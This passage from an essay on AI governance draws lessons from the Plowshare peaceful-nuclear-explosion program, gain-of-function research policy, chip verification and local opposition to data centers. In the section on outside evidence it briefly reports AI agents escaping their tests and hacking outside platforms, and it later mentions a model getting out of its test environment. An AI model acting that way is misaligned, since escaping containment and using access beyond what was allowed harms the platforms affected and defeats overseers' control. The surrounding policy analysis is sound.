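A company with high revenue could still run out of money if its spending commitments were as large as Anthropic's. But a financial collapse would do less to AI than it did to Plowshare. Every nuclear gas well needed new explosives, so the explosions stopped when the funding ended. Trained AI models would still exist after the company that made them failed. A buyer could run them without paying to train them again, so a crash would mostly delay the next generation of models.

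It also matters who profits from a technology. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarizes case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies handle powerful technologies. He expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power, because much of nuclear power's benefit is cleaner air for everybody, and so far he has been right.

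A defender of AI could fairly say that this is the proof of benefit Plowshare never produced. The case that the benefits are real is much stronger for AI than it was for natural gas released by nuclear explosions. But that also makes a dangerous AI capability unlikely to fail for lack of customers, so anyone who wants to limit one will probably have to argue for giving up something useful.

### Evidence that outsiders can collect

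Sweden could detect the debris from Taiga with air filters, without Moscow's permission. The closest equivalent for AI is testing a released model. Testing has one advantage, which is that a tester can repeatedly ask a model for dangerous help before anyone gets hurt, while fallout can be measured only after an explosion.

But the company decides who may use the model and which version they get. If it keeps a model for its own staff, outsiders have nothing to measure unless the model gets out or an employee talks. When AI agents escaped from their tests and hacked outside platforms, the platforms could at least examine their own records. Such evidence is the closest equivalent to radioactive debris crossing a border, but it appears only after something has gone wrong.

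Harm from AI is also harder to trace. Beck could identify Sedan's fuel from its fallout decades later. A software flaw found with AI looks the same as one found by hand, so a rise in attacks doesn't show which model helped, or whether any did.

Some scholars think governments won't act on AI without a disaster. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that nuclear rules were a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki and that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Project Chariot is a partial counterexample, because evidence that biologists and villagers gathered before any explosion helped to stop the harbor. But they needed access to the site and the freedom to publish. Few outside testers have both for the most advanced AI models, and the American government has told its own testing center not to publish.

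Mandatory incident reports could fill part of the gap. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal to copy the reporting systems of nuclear power and aviation, in which AI developers would list ahead of time the events that count as incidents. Plowshare had no such list, which made it easier to count a leaking shot like Gnome as a success.

### Neighbors

Like peaceful nuclear explosions, data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, have met opposition from people who live nearby. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion worth of American data center projects that faced local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Opponents blocked $18 billion worth of these projects and delayed the rest. In the following three months, Data Center Watch counted another $98 billion worth blocked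 or delayed.

Objections to data centers are mostly about electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland, not what the AI can do. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data center called Project Blue, after residents protested about water and power. The developer then pursued the project on the same land, outside the city. The protest led to a cooling system that needed much less water, but did not affect the capabilities of the models that would run there.

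Local opposition can still matter. Some opponents of Project Ketch also had economic motives, which made no difference to the result. If enough towns refused data centers, for whatever reason, AI companies would have less computing power.

But AI companies can get around a refusal more easily than gas companies could. They can build a data center in another county or country and still serve the same customers, whereas a nuclear gas well had to be where the gas was. They can also win over many opponents by paying for new power lines, while nobody found a way to get people to accept radioactive gas.

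National surveys come closer to measuring views of the capability itself. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. That question covers everything from chatbots to job losses. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That fall the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, asked directly about superhuman AI, and 64 percent thought it should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

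In the summer of 1957, just as the AEC was setting up Plowshare, the share of Americans who favored a mutual halt to nuclear tests was also 64 percent. Public support for a halt did not stop Plowshare. Opposition became effective later, when opponents could withhold a lease or a vote. Building permits are the only comparable thing that people worried about AI can withhold.

### Detecting what a treaty forbids

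Seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, although governments still argue about very small ones. Inspectors of peaceful explosions therefore knew that a device had exploded and had to work out its purpose. Training an AI model produces no seismic signal. It uses a great deal of electricity, but Korzekwa points out that a data center training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine, so inspectors might not even know that a training run had taken place.

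Supporters of an AI treaty want to control the hardware. Advanced models need large numbers of specialized chips, which very few companies can make. A government could track the chips, license the largest data centers and let foreign inspectors see how operators used them, much as inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports one researcher's conclusion that this could make verification no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before. Governments would still need to develop the methods early. But Hatz also reports that chips are easier to hide than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that controlling the chips used to train a model matters much less once someone has copied the finished model.

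In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. They don't think chips qualify, because smugglers have already moved many of them to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. They also argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and that its military value rises gradually, whereas even one crude atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world. They would rather work through bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for things many people already have.

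Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models supports Horowitz and Kahn's point about algorithms, and it means that a limit on chips would need constant revision. But nuclear controls had gaps too, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can gain time, and supporters of chip controls may expect no more than that.

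The critics' point that AI has many uses is a weaker objection to capability limits than their point that AI develops gradually. The 1996 test ban prohibited only nuclear explosions and left reactors, medical isotopes and food irradiation alone. An AI treaty could likewise leave most AI alone, but deciding what to restrict would be harder. A general AI model can become better at attacking computers as its developers make it better at programming, whereas no power reactor gradually turns into a bomb as its operators improve it.

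Klyman and Piliero share many of these doubts. They favor rules on behavior, such as the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through hacking. They also claim that nuclear technology was easier to control because "there remain hard lines between peaceful and military use". They write that AI has no such line, since a system that helps design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

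PNEs are a direct counterexample to the claim that peaceful and military nuclear technology can be clearly separated. American and Soviet negotiators spent almost two decades looking for a clear way to distinguish an explosive for digging canals from a warhead, and did not find one. Even reactor fuel is hard to classify. France extracts plutonium from used fuel to make new fuel for power stations, although Klyman and Piliero say that extracting it has no peaceful purpose. Their description of AI fits PNEs well, so PNEs are a closer match for AI than the bombs and reactors that most of the literature uses. Hatz's review doesn't discuss PNEs.

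Experience with other dual-use technologies suggests that treaties depend heavily on inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological technology and arms exports. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no formal inspection system. The Soviet Union joined but ran a secret weapons program, Biopreparat, which employed more than 50,000 people. Other governments learned its scale only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

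Negotiators later drafted an inspection system for the convention, and the United States rejected it in 2001. Wasil and colleagues give two American objections: inspectors might expose companies' secrets, and a violator could still hide work at undeclared sites. Plans to inspect peaceful explosives had failed because of the same dilemma. AI companies guard their finished models and training methods just as closely, so inspectors with enough access to verify a limit might also learn enough to help a rival.

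Wasil and colleagues also recommend offering countries a share of the benefits in return for joining an AI agreement, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. This may well attract members, but Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised benefits that never came. To avoid repeating this, an AI agreement would do better to share particular products that already work, such as a tested medical tool, than to promise access to a whole class of capabilities.

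Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives people words for thinking about rivalry, shows them what has failed, and makes bold proposals seem less absurd. Showing what has failed is the most convincing of these uses. Hatz gives too much credit to the last one, because almost any historical episode can help people imagine bolder proposals, and a comparison that counts as useful whether or not the cases match can't be tested.

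### Three technologies that people held back

A single nuclear program is a narrow basis for a general lesson, so other cases are worth checking. Korzekwa draws on his colleague Jeffrey Heninger's research into three technologies that people avoided or slowed down despite very large potential gains.

One is geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the earth. Korzekwa estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost. He says climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented research on it. But he also reports that the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years after Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo in 2006. The opposition seems to have stopped outdoor experiments more than study. Opponents could then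 say that nobody had shown the method to be safe, which was true partly because they had stopped the experiments.

Nuclear power is closer to Plowshare. Until about 1970, plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then public opposition and stricter rules raised the cost of building them in the United States, tenfold by Korzekwa's account. Companies built fewer plants, so they had fewer chances to learn from building them. Cost and opposition are as hard to separate here as in Plowshare's gas program.

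The third case is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. But the first one for COVID-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Ethical objections, enforced by the review boards that must approve medical experiments, have kept these trials rare.

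These cases suggest that people can hold back a technology even when it has real benefits, so AI's revenue may not make it unstoppable. Korzekwa himself gives the best reason for doubt, which is that in much of this history nobody in particular stood to collect the gains. Pfizer could not have charged the world for getting vaccines a month earlier, and nobody can charge for a cooler climate. Nuclear power is better evidence, because American utilities could have saved tens of billions of dollars a year by replacing coal with it. But those were potential savings, and AI companies are already making money.

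AI may also differ from nuclear power in how much failure is acceptable. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so rules that limit the number of plants also limit the danger. But if one sufficiently powerful AI system could cause a global disaster, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be good enough.

The vaccine case is also a warning against too much caution. Korzekwa notes that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. The AEC had the opposite incentive, since it existed partly to make Plowshare succeed. An AI regulator designed only to correct the AEC's mistake could delay a useful medical model without ever having to account for the patients the model might have helped.

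### Gain-of-function research

The closest current parallel to PNEs may be gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus or other pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread between mammals. They do it to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic and to prepare vaccines and treatments. The experiment deliberately creates the dangerous virus, just as a PNE project deliberately set off a nuclear explosion to dig a canal.

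On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It called the benefits "presumptive" and said reviewers must compare the experiments with safer ways of learning the same things. Yablokov had raised much the same question about the Soviet nuclear explosions, but the U.S. government raised it before funding more experiments.

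The head of the agency funding an experiment could exempt it from the pause as urgently necessary for public health or national security, so each agency decided on exceptions for its own projects. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said the agency had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments during the moratorium. The government had expected to finish a new policy in less than a year, but it took more than three. The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) announced the end of the pause on 19 December 2017, under a new system of review.

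The COVID-19 pandemic then made the subject far more political, although scientists and intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether a laboratory was involved in its origin. A stricter policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that told officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a replacement policy within 120 days.

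That deadline passed in September without a policy. Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the agency on the new rules, called the delay "very disappointing". The government's policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and re-creating an extinct one. Scientists whose research might produce one of these outcomes must write an assessment of the risks and benefits and a plan to prevent that outcome. A new review board then advises the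 funding agency.

Microbiologists defend the research as preparation for outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology warns in its *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) that shutting down several broadly defined kinds of research would make it harder for the country to respond to infectious disease. Allen Segal, one of the society's officers, says in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban. Plowshare's scientists gave the same answer when they proposed cleaner explosives and deeper burial. That is reasonable if accidents are the main danger, but safer laboratories don't prevent people from misusing published results.

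Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own detailed rules, and the 2025 suspension continues until those rules and the review board are in place.

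The history partly fits the PNE pattern. The benefits were hard to demonstrate, the institutions that paid for the work also judged it, and a temporary halt left the program able to resume. But the government could stop much of this research by withholding funding. The 2026 policy doesn't ban privately funded work, so a similar policy would not stop most work on advanced AI, which is privately funded.

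### Rules that could carry over

The lesson that transfers best to AI is that researchers can take the promoter's money and still measure the harm and criticize usefully, as the Chariot biologists showed, if they have access and can publish. Testers of AI models therefore need access to models before release, including those that a company uses only internally, and a right to publish that the company can't cancel. Some results would have to stay secret because they would help attackers, but someone outside the company with the power to act should still see them.

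The outcome of a dispute can depend on which side has the burden of proof. The Rulison plaintiffs had to prove harm, and they lost. At Rio Blanco the burden was on the program's officials, and one poor experiment was enough to stop them. Hatz describes a proposal that would similarly put the burden on AI developers, who would have to show that their work keeps certain risks below limits set in advance.

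Developers could object that nobody can prove a new kind of system safe, so the rule would amount to a ban. That depends on where the limits are and which models they cover. It seems most reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer where a mistake can't be undone, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download. The 2014 virus policy adds a useful requirement to check whether a safer method would bring the same benefit. A company that cites medicine as a reason to build a more dangerous general model should have to show why a narrower one wouldn't work.

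It is hard to separate a technology's promoter from its regulator. The new board for virus research is called independent, and its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up and still make the final decision. The boards that review medical experiments usually belong to the same university or hospital as the researchers, but they can refuse to approve an experiment. Korzekwa suggests considering something similar for AI. The power to refuse probably matters more than who employs the reviewers, as long as they gain nothing by approving. Today's outside testers of AI have expertise but cannot refuse approval.

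The wording of any exemption for benign use matters just as much. If an exemption depends on intentions, anyone can claim peaceful ones, as India did for its 1974 nuclear test. The 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions relied instead on things the other side could check, such as an explosion's location and yield. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows dangerous chemicals for peaceful purposes, but only in types and amounts that fit those purposes, and its inspectors can visit at short notice. An AI exemption could depend on where a model runs, what it is connected to and who can use it, because inspectors can check these more easily than a developer's motives.

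The 2026 virus policy also covers research that turns out to be more dangerous than planned. Scientists must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours, whatever they intended. A research exemption for AI could similarly end as soon as a model got out of its test environment.

But the policy has its own gap on AI in biology. It applies to proposals to make a dangerous computer-designed agent, but it doesn't prohibit the design work itself unless a foreign country or organization on a restricted list is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government chose to have a new group monitor the use of AI in biology instead of barring funds for it. This protects useful research on drugs and vaccines, but it also means that the main safeguard comes after the design exists and doesn't bind laboratories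 that take no federal money.
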